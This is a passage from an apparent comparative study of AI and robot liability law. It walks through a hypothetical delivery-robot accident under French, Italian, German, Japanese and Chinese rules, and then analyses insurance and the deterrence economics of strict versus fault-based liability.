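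The Commission had deliberately chosen a mild measure. In 2020 the European Parliament had called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. Businesses opposed even a reversal of the burden of proof, so the Commission settled for presumptions that defendants could rebut, and left strict liability for a later review. It argued that without common rules, firms would face 27 different liability regimes. It estimated that the package would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025.

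Work on the proposal stopped while the EU negotiated the AI Act, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page on the proposal's history. The Commission updated the text in July 2024. That September, a study by Parliament's research service recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and other software, and making it a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Members of Parliament's legal affairs committee disagreed about whether common rules were necessary.

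On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The US vice-president, JD Vance, had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Frattone thinks American opposition may have played a part, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. In May the internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October. On 3 December the legal affairs committee voted against suing the Commission over the withdrawal (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

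### Will national courts fill the gap?

Frattone expects the withdrawal to hurt victims more than businesses. The proposal left the definition of fault and the standard of proof to each country, so firms would still have needed lawyers in each one. Victims lost the proposed disclosure orders and presumption. Frattone fears that without them, fewer people will sue and more cases will end in settlements that hide who was responsible. Results will also vary by country, as they would for the 30 consumers in the inspection example.

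Rimkute argues in *AI Liability After the AILD Withdrawal* that courts will reach similar results anyway. The principle of effectiveness would require them to, because it bars national rules that make it excessively difficult to enforce rights under EU law. In the competition cases *Crehan* and *Manfredi*, the Court of Justice held that victims of a breach of EU law must be able to claim compensation, although the EU had no common liability rules in that field. Rimkute would apply the same reasoning to breaches of the AI Act.

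Rimkute relies on *Sanofi Pasteur* for the question of proof. This 2017 judgment concerned a man who fell ill after a hepatitis B vaccination, when medical research had neither confirmed nor excluded a link. The Court of Justice held that national courts must not require proof from medical research or reject all circumstantial evidence, because victims could then hardly ever succeed. National judges already use such evidence. In France, for example, if a patient caught an infection after a transfusion and has no other plausible source for it, the clinic may have to prove that the blood was clean. Rimkute adds that courts can draw conclusions against a party that withholds evidence, much as the withdrawn directive would have required.

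*Sanofi Pasteur* is of limited help to AI victims. The case concerned the product liability directive, which gives injured people a right to compensation that the AI Act lacks. The judgment also forbids courts to treat causation as proved automatically whenever certain facts are present. It requires judges to consider circumstantial evidence but doesn't specify how much is enough.

A better precedent may be a 2023 case against Mercedes-Benz. The Court of Justice held that EU rules on approving vehicles also protect individual buyers, so a buyer whose car has an illegal emissions device must be able to claim compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had rejected such claims where the manufacturer was only negligent, but it changed its position three months later. If the Court of Justice decided that the AI Act's duties protect individuals in the same way, national courts would have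 to follow. In a 2017 case on faulty breast implants, however, the Court of Justice largely left national law to decide whether a body that inspects manufacturers owes compensation to patients. No court appears to have ruled on whether the AI Act's duties protect individuals.

Even if Rimkute is right about the AI Act, the argument covers only claims for breaking EU law, so it doesn't help someone harmed by a system on which the Act imposes no relevant duty. Judges would also find it hard to create disclosure before a lawsuit by themselves. A court can hold a missing document against a defendant only if a rule required the defendant to produce it, and French law allows early disclosure orders more readily than German law.

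Mindy Duffourc is less troubled by the withdrawal, arguing in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* that fault depends so much on local legal traditions that common rules may develop better from national judgments than from EU legislation. The proposal also avoided the hardest question, which is who is at fault when an opaque system makes a mistake. A hospital may choose diagnostic software because it is more accurate than doctors, but the software may still miss a tumour. If neither the hospital nor the developer breached a duty, the presumption would not have applied, because there would have been no fault to link to the harm.

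## How would one robot accident be decided in different countries?

Suppose a grocery shop owns a delivery robot that weighs 40 kg and travels on the pavement at up to 6 km/h. The developer that built the robot updates its software over the internet, most recently four days before the accident. The robot swerves and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks her hip. Her lost wages and medical costs come to €100,000. She did nothing wrong. The logs show that the robot detected her late, but not why. The shop had followed the manual and the developer had tested the update, so nobody can identify a careless act.

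In practice, health or social insurance would pay some of her costs and try to recover them from the same defendants. To keep the comparison simple, we assume she bears the whole loss herself and the developer put the robot on the market after 9 December 2026, when the EU's new product liability rules start to apply.

### France and Italy: the shop pays

In France she would sue the shop as the robot's keeper under Article 1242. Courts usually presume that a moving thing played an active role in the harm and that its owner is its keeper, and both presumptions would help her. The shop could argue that the developer had the real control because it could change the robot's behaviour overnight. That argument is fairly weak here, since the shop decided when and where the robot went out and could have switched it off. If the court accepted it, the developer would owe her the same €100,000 as keeper,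 so she should sue both.

A French court might instead class the robot as a land motor vehicle, in which case the 1985 law on traffic accidents would replace Article 1242. In 2004 the Cour de cassation treated a ride-on lawnmower as a motor vehicle, but it mentioned the driver's seat, which a delivery robot doesn't have. The victim would very probably win under either rule.

Italian law leads to a similar result through Article 2051. The victim could easily prove custody and causation, and a failed update is unlikely to count as a fortuitous event. The result would be less certain if she had been careless, for example by walking into the robot while looking at her phone, because Italian courts can treat her own conduct as the fortuitous event and refuse all compensation.

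### Germany: the robot is too slow

German law has no general rule of liability for damage caused by things, and the pedestrian can't prove fault under § 823(1), so a claim against the shop would probably fail. Analogies with the liability rules for animals or employees are too uncertain to rely on.

The Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a motor vehicle strictly liable, but § 8 exempts vehicles that can't go faster than 20 km/h. Since 2021 this exemption has not applied to a vehicle driving itself with an autonomous driving function that meets the Act's requirements, which include official approval of the vehicle and its operating area. If the robot had these approvals, the shop would be strictly liable however slowly the robot moved. A pavement robot running on a special permit probably wouldn't meet these requirements.

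The injured pedestrian has a better claim against the developer, as manufacturer under the new Product Liability Act. The two sides would dispute whether the robot obviously malfunctioned when it swerved into her in daylight or was avoiding something else. An obvious malfunction would let the court presume a defect. If she wins, the developer owes her the full €100,000. The Act gives her a firm legal basis for the claim, but it is uncertain whether a court would find a defect.

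### Japan: the warehouse robot in METI's guidance

In Japan she would also sue the developer, under Article 3 of the Product Liability Act. The shop is liable only for negligence, which nobody can show. A fictional case in METI's guidance gives the best indication of how a court would judge the defect.

A logistics firm uses mobile robots in a warehouse where people also work. Each robot weighs 300 kg, can carry 500 kg and moves at about walking pace. The manufacturer supplies both the robot and its software. Before buying the robots, the firm assessed the risks in its warehouse, as employers are expected to do under Japanese workplace safety law. A robot then hits an employee.

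In forklift accidents, Japanese courts have found the driver negligent and made the employer pay, but a mobile robot has no driver. METI therefore looks at the manufacturer first, because what the logistics firm should have done depends on how safe the robot is and what the manufacturer explained about it.

METI takes two tests for a defect from the debate about self-driving cars. The first is whether the robot has a lower accident rate than people doing the same work. The second is whether an ordinary forklift driver would have avoided the particular accident. METI considers both useful but neither sufficient, because there is still too little accident data on these robots and because a forklift is a different machine that needs different safety measures.

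METI therefore asks mainly whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the accident, given how and where the customer used the robot. A court should respect a design that the manufacturer and the customer agreed on after the risk assessment. An alternative costing far more than they had agreed to spend would rarely be reasonable. METI applies this approach to three collisions:

| Cause of the collision | Manufacturer | Logistics firm |
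|---|---|---|
| A software bug made the robot underestimate its stopping distance | Probably liable for a design defect | Probably not liable, since it could hardly plan for the bug |
| The firm neglected to clean the robot, so its sensors reacted late | Probably not liable if it explained the maintenance and built in a safeguard, such as a warning about weak sensors | May be liable |
| The image recognition missed a worker carrying a ladder sideways, who then stepped in front of the robot | Probably not liable, since the emergency stop worked and it had warned of the limitation | May be liable for running the robot during a disruption |

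In the first collision, a good overall safety record would help the manufacturer, but it would probably still be liable because the bug disabled a basic safety function.

The delivery robot's developer would find it harder to defend itself than the warehouse robot's manufacturer. METI warns that a robot in an open space must cope with children, elderly people and unexpected changes, so a court may require a higher general level of safety. The shop can't train passers-by or rearrange the street. Unlike the warehouse employee, the pedestrian also isn't protected by an employer's duty to keep her safe or by workers' accident insurance, which pays for treatment regardless of fault.

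In Japan, the four-day-old update could decide the case. METI's study group disagreed about how the Product Liability Act, which focuses on defects at delivery, applies to a robot that a later update made dangerous. One view is that the update counts only if the robot already had a defect at delivery that an update needed to fix. Otherwise, the pedestrian would have to prove negligence and would lose. The other view is that if everyone expected updates from the start, the court can consider everything up to the last update, because the manufacturer has in effect delivered new internal workings.

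Another suggestion in the study group was to treat delivery as continuing while the robot is in use. The developer could then be liable without negligence for leaving a known safety problem unfixed, but could still plead the development-risk defence. No Japanese court has yet accepted that defence, although METI thinks the first successful case might involve AI.

The fact that some of the software may run on the developer's servers matters less. In another METI example, a robot's built-in language model misdiagnoses an overheating battery as a faulty sensor and advises a worker to switch off a charging safeguard. The battery catches fire and burns the customer's stock. METI considers that product liability can apply even if the model runs elsewhere on a network, because the manufacturer supplied the model and the robot as one system. The pedestrian could use the same argument, since the developer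 in her case also supplied both.

### China: a defect again

In China the shop would also escape liability, because the Opinions of September 2026 make fault-based liability the default. The pedestrian would claim against the developer as the robot's producer under Article 1202 of the Civil Code, and would have to prove a defect and a causal link. Sun's article in 法治日报 lists factors a court should weigh in deciding whether an AI product is defective, including its nature and purpose, its ability to learn by itself, and how far the user controls it. The last two help the pedestrian, because the shop could only send the robot out and recall it. Whether a single unexplained swerve proves a defect is as uncertain as in Japan, but Article 1202 clearly covers a physical robot.

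| Country | Likely defendant | Legal basis | What she must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Shop, as keeper | Civil Code, Article 1242, or the 1985 traffic law | The robot hit her; ownership creates a presumption that the shop was keeper | €100,000; fairly firm |
| Italy | Shop, as custodian | Civil Code, Article 2051 | Custody and causation | €100,000; fairly firm |
| Germany | Developer, as manufacturer | New Product Liability Act | A defect and causation, with possible presumptions | €100,000 if she establishes a defect; legal basis firm, defect open |
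| Japan | Developer, as manufacturer | Product Liability Act, Article 3 | A defect at delivery and causation | Uncertain, above all if the update was the cause |
| China | Developer, as producer | Civil Code, Article 1202 | A defect and causation | Legal basis firm, defect open |

If the developer went bankrupt, the pedestrian would probably recover nothing in Germany, Japan or China unless the developer's insurer paid. In France and Italy she could still claim against the shop, which would bear the loss because it could not recover the money from the developer.

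### If the robot were a self-driving car

If the same software had been driving a car when it knocked her down, and everything else were the same, the car's keeper would have to pay in Germany. Under § 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper is strictly liable if a vehicle injures someone while in operation. The keeper is the person who uses the car on their own account and has actual control over its use, so this could be the shop. She must prove only that the car's operation caused her injury. The keeper's one general defence is force majeure, and a software failure doesn't count because it comes from the car.

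German law normally caps the keeper's liability under the Act at €5 million for deaths and injuries in one accident, but the cap is €10 million where an automated driving system caused the harm. The victim can also claim directly from the car's insurer. Her own carelessness can reduce the award. If somebody had taken the car without the keeper's knowledge and consent, that person would be liable instead of the keeper, unless the keeper had carelessly made this possible.

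A German victim's position therefore depends heavily on whether she was hit by a car or a slow robot. The speed limit makes some sense as a rough measure of danger, since a fast car does far more damage than a 40 kg robot, but it has nothing to do with how hard it is to prove what went wrong in the software.

The French law of 5 July 1985 protects pedestrians even better. It applies when a motor vehicle is "involved" in a traffic accident, which is a looser test than causation. The driver or keeper can't plead force majeure or blame a third party. For injuries, a pedestrian's own carelessness doesn't matter unless it was inexcusable and the only cause of the accident, and courts interpret this exception very narrowly. A pedestrian who crosses on a red light while reading a message would normally still recover in full. A pedestrian under 16 or over 70 would lose the claim only by deliberately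 seeking the injury. The insurer must normally make an injured victim an offer within eight months of the accident, or pay interest at double the legal rate.

Japan's 1955 law on car accidents shows how much the burden of proof matters. A person who operates a car for their own benefit must compensate anyone it injures unless they prove that they and the driver took proper care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no defect. In the robot case, the pedestrian instead had to prove a defect in software she had never seen. In Italy, Article 2054 makes the driver and the owner liable for harm from a construction defect even if they were careful.

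European countries differ on details such as whether a technical defect excuses the keeper and whether the law protects the person in the driving seat, two of the points Geistfeld and colleagues compare. These differences matter less to a pedestrian than having a keeper to sue at all.

### China's rule when the car and the driver both fail

China's Opinions apply existing law to both self-driving cars and cars that assist a driver. Yicai's *读懂最高法新规* (2026), a Chinese business news article, explains the order the drafters expect courts to follow. The court first decides what each party owes under the ordinary traffic rules. Under Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, the car's side must compensate a pedestrian who did nothing wrong, even if nobody in the car was careless. The court then decides who on the car's side should finally bear the loss. If a defect caused the accident, the victim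 can also claim directly from the manufacturer or seller.

The Opinions add a rule for driver assistance, where a person must still watch the road. If a defect in the car and the driver's fault combine to cause the same harm, the victim can sue both the driver and the manufacturer or seller. Article 1172 then divides the loss between them. Suppose the assistance system fails to brake for the pedestrian while the driver is reading a message. If the court attributes 60% of the responsibility to the defect, the manufacturer owes €60,000 and the driver €40,000. If the court can't determine the shares, each owes €50,000.

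According to Yicai, the drafters wanted to help victims whose driver has no money and too little insurance. The rule adds a richer defendant, but each defendant owes only a share, so the pedestrian would bear the €40,000 if the driver and the driver's insurer couldn't pay it. In Germany, the keeper and the manufacturer would each owe her the whole sum, up to the legal cap.

Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court, in a guiding case in February 2026, held drivers responsible even after they leave the driver's seat. The driver in that case was drunk and asleep in the passenger seat, and had fitted a device to fool the car's monitoring. The rule covers the most common kind of automation. According to 法治日报, 70.5% of new cars sold in China in 2026 had systems that combine steering and speed control under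 a driver's supervision, while the first cars that can drive themselves under certain conditions had only begun to use roads in specified areas.

The Opinions don't cover how to share liability when a car drives itself. Zhang Li, a law professor interviewed by Yicai, attributes this to the lack of a driver but thinks people in the car might still have a duty to supervise it.

In China National Radio's *智能驾驶发生交通事故谁来赔？* (2026), judges of the Beijing Financial Court work through a fictional case that falls between these two situations. A man lends a friend a car that can drive itself under certain conditions but may ask the driver to take over. A few days after a remote update, the car seriously injures a pedestrian. The manufacturer's logs show the car had asked the friend to take over. The friend says there was no time to react.

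One of the judges, Lin Wenbiao, proposes holding the manufacturer liable if the system was driving and had not asked for help, and the driver liable if he failed to take over within a reasonable time. In the fictional case, the system was defective and the friend was too slow to take over, so both share the liability. The owner isn't liable, because lending the car was not careless. In Germany, a keeper who lent a car to a friend would remain liable.

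The pedestrian doesn't have to wait for the friend and the manufacturer to settle their dispute. The car's compulsory insurer pays first, then the insurer that sold the owner 2 million yuan of additional cover. Both insurers can recover from the manufacturer afterwards. A draft traffic law, which China's legislature first discussed in August 2026, would make manufacturers or importers responsible for traffic offences committed while a car drives itself. The judges said that insurers couldn't use this as a reason to refuse a victim's claim.

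### Why insurance makes the keeper rule work

Strict liability for cars works because the law requires keepers to insure. The rule would be harsh if keepers had to cover the damages themselves, but a careful keeper loses only the premium, and the pedestrian has a defendant who can pay. She can also find the insurer from the number plate without knowing who wrote the software.

The insurer is better placed than she is to argue about defects. It has lawyers and engineers, and it sees many accidents involving the same model, so it can notice when an update leads to a series of collisions. It still needs the driving data, and Li Li, one of the Beijing judges, suggests that policies authorise access to it and set out how a policyholder can prove that the system was active.

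Insurance can't replace a liability rule, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. The German shop may well have business insurance that covers its robot, but the policy won't help the pedestrian if the shop isn't liable to her. EU law doesn't require motor insurance for such a robot, because the duty covers only vehicles that can exceed 25 km/h, or that weigh more than 25 kg and can exceed 14 km/h. A legislature that wanted to protect her would have to make the shop strictly liable and require it to insure.

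This would be fairly easy for delivery robots, because a city can count and register them and insurers already know how to value the injuries. If 50,000 robots caused 100 accidents like this one a year, the total cost would be €10 million, or €200 per robot before the insurer's own costs. Insurers would have to guess the accident rate at first, since data on delivery robots is scarce, as METI noted for warehouse robots.

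Robots running the same software can fail together, which makes them harder to insure. Car drivers mostly make mistakes independently, so insurers can predict yearly losses fairly well, but a single bad update could send thousands of robots into pedestrians on the same morning. Insurers already face this risk with cars that receive remote updates. A liability cap would limit the loss to any one insurer, as would reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own largest losses.

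Software without a body is harder to insure in this way. The law could require a letting agency to insure against wrongful rejections by its screening program, but the applicant may never learn that a program was involved, and the value of a lost flat is debatable. For a general chatbot, the natural policyholder is the developer. There are only a few large developers, so insurance would pool little risk, and each developer would mostly pay for its own losses through its premiums.

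The European Parliament's 2020 proposal dealt with some of this by limiting strict liability and compulsory insurance to operators of high-risk AI and capping compensation. Kim's suggestion of no-fault liability backed by insurance would work best for self-driving cars, the case it started from, and nearly as well for a robot on the pavement. Before extending it to an invented accusation or a bad answer about a university campus, legislators would have to decide which of these losses deserve compensation when nobody was at fault.

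## Do these rules reward developers for making AI safer?

Liability can prevent accidents as well as compensate victims. A delivery robot developer that expects to pay for the injuries its robots cause has a reason to buy better sensors, but it has less reason if it expects injured people to lose in court. Economists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly for cars and consumer goods, and their models apply fairly easily to AI. There is much less evidence of how firms actually behave.

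### One safeguard under two rules

Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer can spend €60 per robot on a safeguard that cuts the robot's chance of causing a €1,000 loss over its lifetime from 20% to 10%. The expected loss, meaning the loss multiplied by its probability, falls from €200 to €100, so the safeguard is worth its €60 cost.

If every victim recovers under strict liability, the developer also has a financial reason to buy the safeguard. Each robot costs it an average of €200 in compensation without the safeguard, and a total of €160 with it (€60 for the safeguard and €100 for the accidents that still happen). Under fault liability, a court that knew these figures would find it careless to leave the safeguard out, so the developer would pay €200 without the safeguard but only €60 with it, because a careful developer owes nothing for the remaining accidents. The developer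 therefore buys the safeguard under either rule. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey by a Harvard economist, gives the general proof, which dates from 1973.

Fault-based and strict liability differ in who bears the remaining €100. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of a driver who always takes care but sometimes hits a pedestrian anyway. Under a fault rule the driver never pays for these accidents, so he ignores the risk when he decides how much to drive, and makes trips he has little reason to make. Similarly, a careful taxi firm's fares leave out the cost of its accidents, so passengers take too many rides. Under strict liability the fares would include that cost, and fewer people would ride.

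An AI developer that deploys more widely is like a driver who drives more miles. Suppose each robot earns the developer €90 before it pays for safeguards or accidents. Under the fault rule, the developer makes €30 per robot and sells as many as it can. Under strict liability, it loses €70 per robot, so it has to raise the price, make the robot safer or not deploy it. If the €90 is all that anyone gains from the robot, not deploying it is the right result, because each robot does more harm than good.

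But people other than the developer may gain from the robot. If each robot brought a further €100 of benefit to customers and to firms that learn from the design, society would be €30 better off with it, but strict liability would still keep it off the market. This is the best economic argument for treating a young industry leniently, though it doesn't explain why the pedestrian should bear the cost of that benefit.

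Fault rules also give developers no reason to take precautions that a court can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. A judge can't reconstruct that and so can't require it, which leaves a driver who thinks only of liability with no reason to check. With AI, a judge can see whether a developer ran a test, but will find it much harder to see how hard the testers tried to break the system, or whether the developer trained a safer version and dropped it because it was slower. A strictly liable developer has a reason to take such precautions even if nobody ever finds out about them.

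Unlike passers-by, customers can choose a safer seller. Shavell shows that if they know how risky each seller is, sellers take care even without liability, since a dangerous restaurant loses its diners. If customers know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen more thoroughly can't charge more for its meals, so it doesn't do the extra cleaning. Chatbot users are probably closer to the second case. They know that chatbots make mistakes, but few could say which one makes the fewest mistakes about medicines.

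### When valid claims fail

In the calculations so far, every victim with a valid claim recovers compensation, but many won't because AI claims are hard to prove. If only 40% of valid claims succeed under strict liability, the safeguard saves the developer €40 in compensation and costs €60, so the developer leaves it out. The developer adds the safeguard only if at least 60% of valid claims succeed.

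A fault rule can still give developers a reason to buy a safeguard when more claims fail, because buying it removes their whole liability. If 40% of claims succeed, a careless developer pays €80 on average, while a careful one pays only €60 for the safeguard. In this example, developers buy the safeguard as long as more than 30% of claims succeed.

| Rule | How often claims succeed | Average cost without the safeguard | Average cost with it | Does the developer buy it? |
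|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Always | €200 | €160 | Yes |
| Strict liability | 40% | €80 | €100 | No |
| Fault | Always if careless, never if careful | €200 | €60 | Yes |
| Fault | 40% if careless, never if careful | €80 | €60 | Yes |
| Fault | 25% if careless, never if careful | €50 | €60 | No |
| Fault | 40% if careless, 25% if careful | €80 | €85 | No |

Comparing the rules at the same success rate makes the fault rule look better than it is, because a victim who must prove carelessness will usually win less often than one who need not. If 70% of claims succeed under strict liability and 25% under the fault rule, the developer buys the safeguard under strict liability but not under the fault rule. If courts can't reliably tell careful developers from careless ones (last row), taking care is no longer worth the cost to developers.

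How courts calculate damages can also remove the fault rule's advantage. Under the proportional damages that two Japanese courts used in the Minamata cases, a careless developer would owe only for the extra accidents it caused, or €100 per robot. If only 40% of valid claims succeeded, it would expect to pay €40 per robot and would leave the safeguard out. Proportional damages encourage developers to add safeguards only if most victims with valid claims win.

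Some victims never sue because a lawsuit would cost more than they lost. In Shavell's example, a victim would have to spend 200 to sue over a loss of 100. The threat of a lawsuit would lead the injurer to spend 1 on care, which would cut the chance of harm from certainty to 1%, but the victim won't sue, so the injurer takes no care. Many AI harms are too small to justify a lawsuit, such as a wrong answer that wastes a user's afternoon, or a lost flat that the applicant replaces a month later. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. American estimates in the same survey put the cost of lawyers, courts and the parties' time at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

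A developer may also be unable to pay full damages. If a start-up could pay at most €300 of the €1,000, the safeguard would save it only €30. This weakens the incentive under both strict and fault liability, especially for the largest harms, since a sufficiently bad accident could cost more than any company owns. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations in choosing between liability and direct safety regulation: whether injurers can pay, whether they might never face a lawsuit, administrative cost, and whether firms or authorities know more about the risk. Developers usually know their own systems far better than authorities do, which favours liability, but the problems in AI claims mostly favour regulation.

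The textbook remedy when some claims fail is to increase the award for those that succeed. If 40% of claims succeed, a strictly liable developer that pays two and a half times the loss in each pays the full loss on average, which restores the right incentive. Civil-law courts normally award only the loss itself, so this remedy is mostly unavailable. China is a partial exception because its Civil Code allows punitive damages against a producer that knowingly sells a defective product which kills somebody or seriously harms their health. The Supreme People's Court's Opinions add that sellers who use AI to impersonate celebrities may have to pay punitive damages if this amounts to fraud, according to the court system's newspaper, 人民法院报. Both rules target deliberate wrongdoing, so a developer that simply skipped a safeguard would normally pay only for the loss.

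### When nobody knows the standard

In the model, the fault rule works well because the developer knows what the court will demand. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) analyzes what happens when the developer doesn't know, and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) is a later treatment of the same question.

Uncertainty about how much care courts will require can weaken or strengthen a developer's incentive to take precautions. A careless developer may escape liability, which reduces the benefit of being careful. But each extra precaution also improves the developer's chance of avoiding liability altogether, which by itself makes the precaution worth more to the developer than the harm it prevents. Either effect can be stronger, even when courts are equally likely to demand too much and too little.

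Suppose an accident would cause €1,000 of harm, and a developer that has bought the first safeguard fears a 60% chance that, after an accident, a court would find it careless for not having another. With a 10% chance of an accident, its expected liability is €60 per robot. The additional safeguard costs €50 and cuts the chance of an accident to 8%, which prevents €20 of expected harm. It also cuts the chance of losing in court after an accident to 10%, so expected liability falls to €8. The developer saves €52 by spending €50, even though the safeguard costs more than the harm it prevents.

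Instead of the additional safeguard, the developer could buy a €30 file of risk assessments that prevents no accidents. If the file lowers the chance of losing in court from 60% to 20%, the developer's expected bill falls from €60 to €20, so it buys the file. The developer benefits from anything that helps persuade a judge, whether or not it makes the robot safer.

Multiplying the award can make this worse. Calfee and Craswell show that the usual multiplier, one divided by the chance of paying, is too large when the defendant can escape all liability by taking care, as under an ordinary fault rule. Developers would then spend too much on precautions and records. Calfee and Craswell suggest that courts could adjust what a slightly careless defendant pays, or raise or lower the standard of care to offset how firms respond to uncertainty. They admit that either adjustment would be hard to get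 right in practice.

Firms dislike uncertainty even when it doesn't change how careful they are. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a firm that has already chosen the best level of care gains little by adjusting it slightly, but loses a good deal when uncertainty makes an authority more likely to disapprove. They are therefore not surprised that large companies lobby for clear rules and accept less favourable ones to get them. Japanese industry's requests for clarity, which helped to produce METI's guidance, fit this account. These requests show that uncertainty harms firms, but not whether the firms were taking too much care or too little.

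Some vagueness may also be useful. A developer knows things about its system that no legislator could write into a rule, and a general duty of reasonable care obliges it to use that knowledge. Under a precise rule, it has less reason to do more than the rule requires.

### Safety or paperwork in Japan and China

METI gives firms credit for following Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. That credit would reward safety if judges checked that a firm's precautions worked, but only paperwork if they stopped at its risk assessment. Judges would need technical help to check the precautions but not to read the assessment, so they would be tempted to stop at the assessment.

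Foreseeability rules can also discourage testing. A firm that tests more finds more dangers, and it can't later call those dangers unforeseeable. If it fixes nine out of ten and the tenth hurts somebody, its own report becomes the best evidence against it. The law limits this effect by asking what a firm *could* have foreseen, so wilful ignorance is no defence, but a victim will find it easier to prove what the developer wrote down than what it should have discovered. Strict liability avoids this problem because the firm pays whether or not it knew of the danger, so it has no reason to avoid finding out.

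China's court system wants to leave room for error, provided developers take care. According to Dang, the Supreme People's Court's annual report for 2025 gave two reasons why a generative AI error in one case was not an infringement: the developer had exercised due diligence, and the plaintiff had suffered no actual harm. The first reason rewards care, as does the Opinions' list of factors for judging fault. The second doesn't depend on care, so a ruling based on it alone would have given developers no incentive to take more or less care.

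Chinese developers also have good reason to keep records. Zhao expects a company's handling of training data, its safeguards, its technical records and its response to complaints to affect its liability later. Engineers can't trace a fault in an undocumented system, and victims can't prove one, so record-keeping is wasteful only when companies do it instead of the work the records describe.

China's notice rule for false statements has a more predictable effect. Because a provider normally owes nothing until someone complains, it has a strong reason to handle complaints quickly but little legal reason to prevent the first false accusation. If only one victim in fifty finds out and complains, the provider faces legal risk for only that one. Similarly, developers of free open-source code qualify for an exemption by disclosing its functions and safety risks. This helps firms that build on the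 code, but the developers don't have to fix anything.

The judicial committee wanted to restrain developers' pursuit of profit, according to 人民法院报, but the Opinions give judges few ways to do so when a developer has taken reasonable care. Judges can set a high standard of care. Even then, the developer in the example, whose robots cause €100 of harm each, would pay only for its safeguards and would still sell as many robots as possible.

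### When the person who pays can't fix the robot

In France the pedestrian would recover damages from the shop, which can't rewrite the robot's software. This affects the developer only indirectly, through the price the shop will pay. A shop that expects to pay €200 in damages per robot, or €100 for a robot with the safeguard, should be willing to pay up to €100 more for the safer one. The safeguard costs the developer €60, so both gain if the price rises by between €60 and €100.

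The keeper rule rewards a developer for making a safer robot only if the shop can tell which robot is safer, and a grocer usually can't. The shop's insurer may be able to, and can then charge less to insure the safer model. If neither can tell, the rule still compensates the pedestrian and may lead shops to send out fewer robots, but it gives the developer very little reason to add the safeguard. A successful claim by the shop against the developer would provide that reason, but the shop would have to prove a defect, and it faces the same obstacles as the pedestrian in doing so.

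Insurance can also weaken the incentive. According to Shavell's survey, an insurer that can see its customer's precautions will set the premium accordingly. A developer with the safeguard pays €100 and one without it pays €200, so the incentive remains. If the insurer can't see whether a developer has it, both pay the same premium, and a fully insured developer saves nothing by buying the safeguard. The usual remedy is to leave part of the loss uninsured. In the example, the developer would have to bear at least €600 of each €1,000 loss for the safeguard to pay for itself.

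Some insurers in the United States sought to exclude AI from their coverage in 2025. The *Financial Times* reported in November that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them sell policies that excluded AI-related liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers worried one model's mistake could cause thousands of losses at once.

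Others began to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays out when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the initial assessment. For example, a chatbot whose accuracy dropped from 95% to 85% could trigger a payout. This cover requires somebody to measure the system before the insurer accepts it, which provides the observation that Shavell's model needs. An exclusion instead leaves the whole loss with the firm. That strengthens a rich firm's incentive to make its AI safer but does little for a poor firm's incentive, and it leaves the poor firm's victim with nothing.

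### What researchers have measured

No study appears to have measured whether liability rules have made any developer's AI safer. The most important number in the example, the share of valid claims that succeed, is unknown for AI in all of the countries compared here. The closest Chinese figure Zhao gives is that courts concluded 908 disputes over data ownership and transactions in 2025, a quarter more than the year before. That figure doesn't show how many people sought compensation for harm by AI.

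For older products the results are mixed. In 1993 the American economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared manufacturers' spending on research with the cost of their product liability insurance. At low and moderate liability costs, firms that faced more liability spent more on research, about 15% more at the average liability cost, and much of the effect was on product design. At very high costs, firms that faced more liability spent less. This suggests that moderate liability pushes firms to redesign their products and that extreme liability discourages research, although a comparison between industries can't rule out other explanations.

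Two studies of medical devices by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo come closer to an experiment. In one, they found that patenting of new devices fell in American states that limited doctors' liability, probably because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. In the other, they followed the market for implants after a jaw implant failed in the late 1980s and patients sued the chemical companies that had supplied the raw material. DuPont had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant and won nearly all the cases, but it stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Patents for implants fell by about a third compared with other medical devices. Congress protected such suppliers by statute in 1998.

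The implant case shows a risk of making every contributor to an AI system liable. The supplier of a cheap, general component gains little from a risky use of it and may withdraw from that market. A company that publishes a free language model is in much the same position as DuPont. But these studies counted patents, and a fall in patents could mean fewer dangerous devices as well as fewer good ones.

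Bertolini finds no evidence that European product liability law led firms to invest more in safety. He attributes safer products to safety legislation and firms' concern for their reputation, and notes that claimants brought few cases under the 1985 directive and won even fewer. The model predicts this result, because firms have little reason to change when few victims succeed. The directive's record is therefore weak evidence against liability rules that victims can use successfully.

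When the European Commission proposed its AI liability directive, it cited a 2020 survey in which 43% of the European companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. These companies were mostly prospective users, and they answered before generative AI spread. The survey can't show how many of them held back because of liability, or whether clearer rules would have changed their minds. The opinion METI reports, that the lack of precedents discourages AI development, comes from meetings and isn't quantified.

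### Keep the general law, or make one operator pay?

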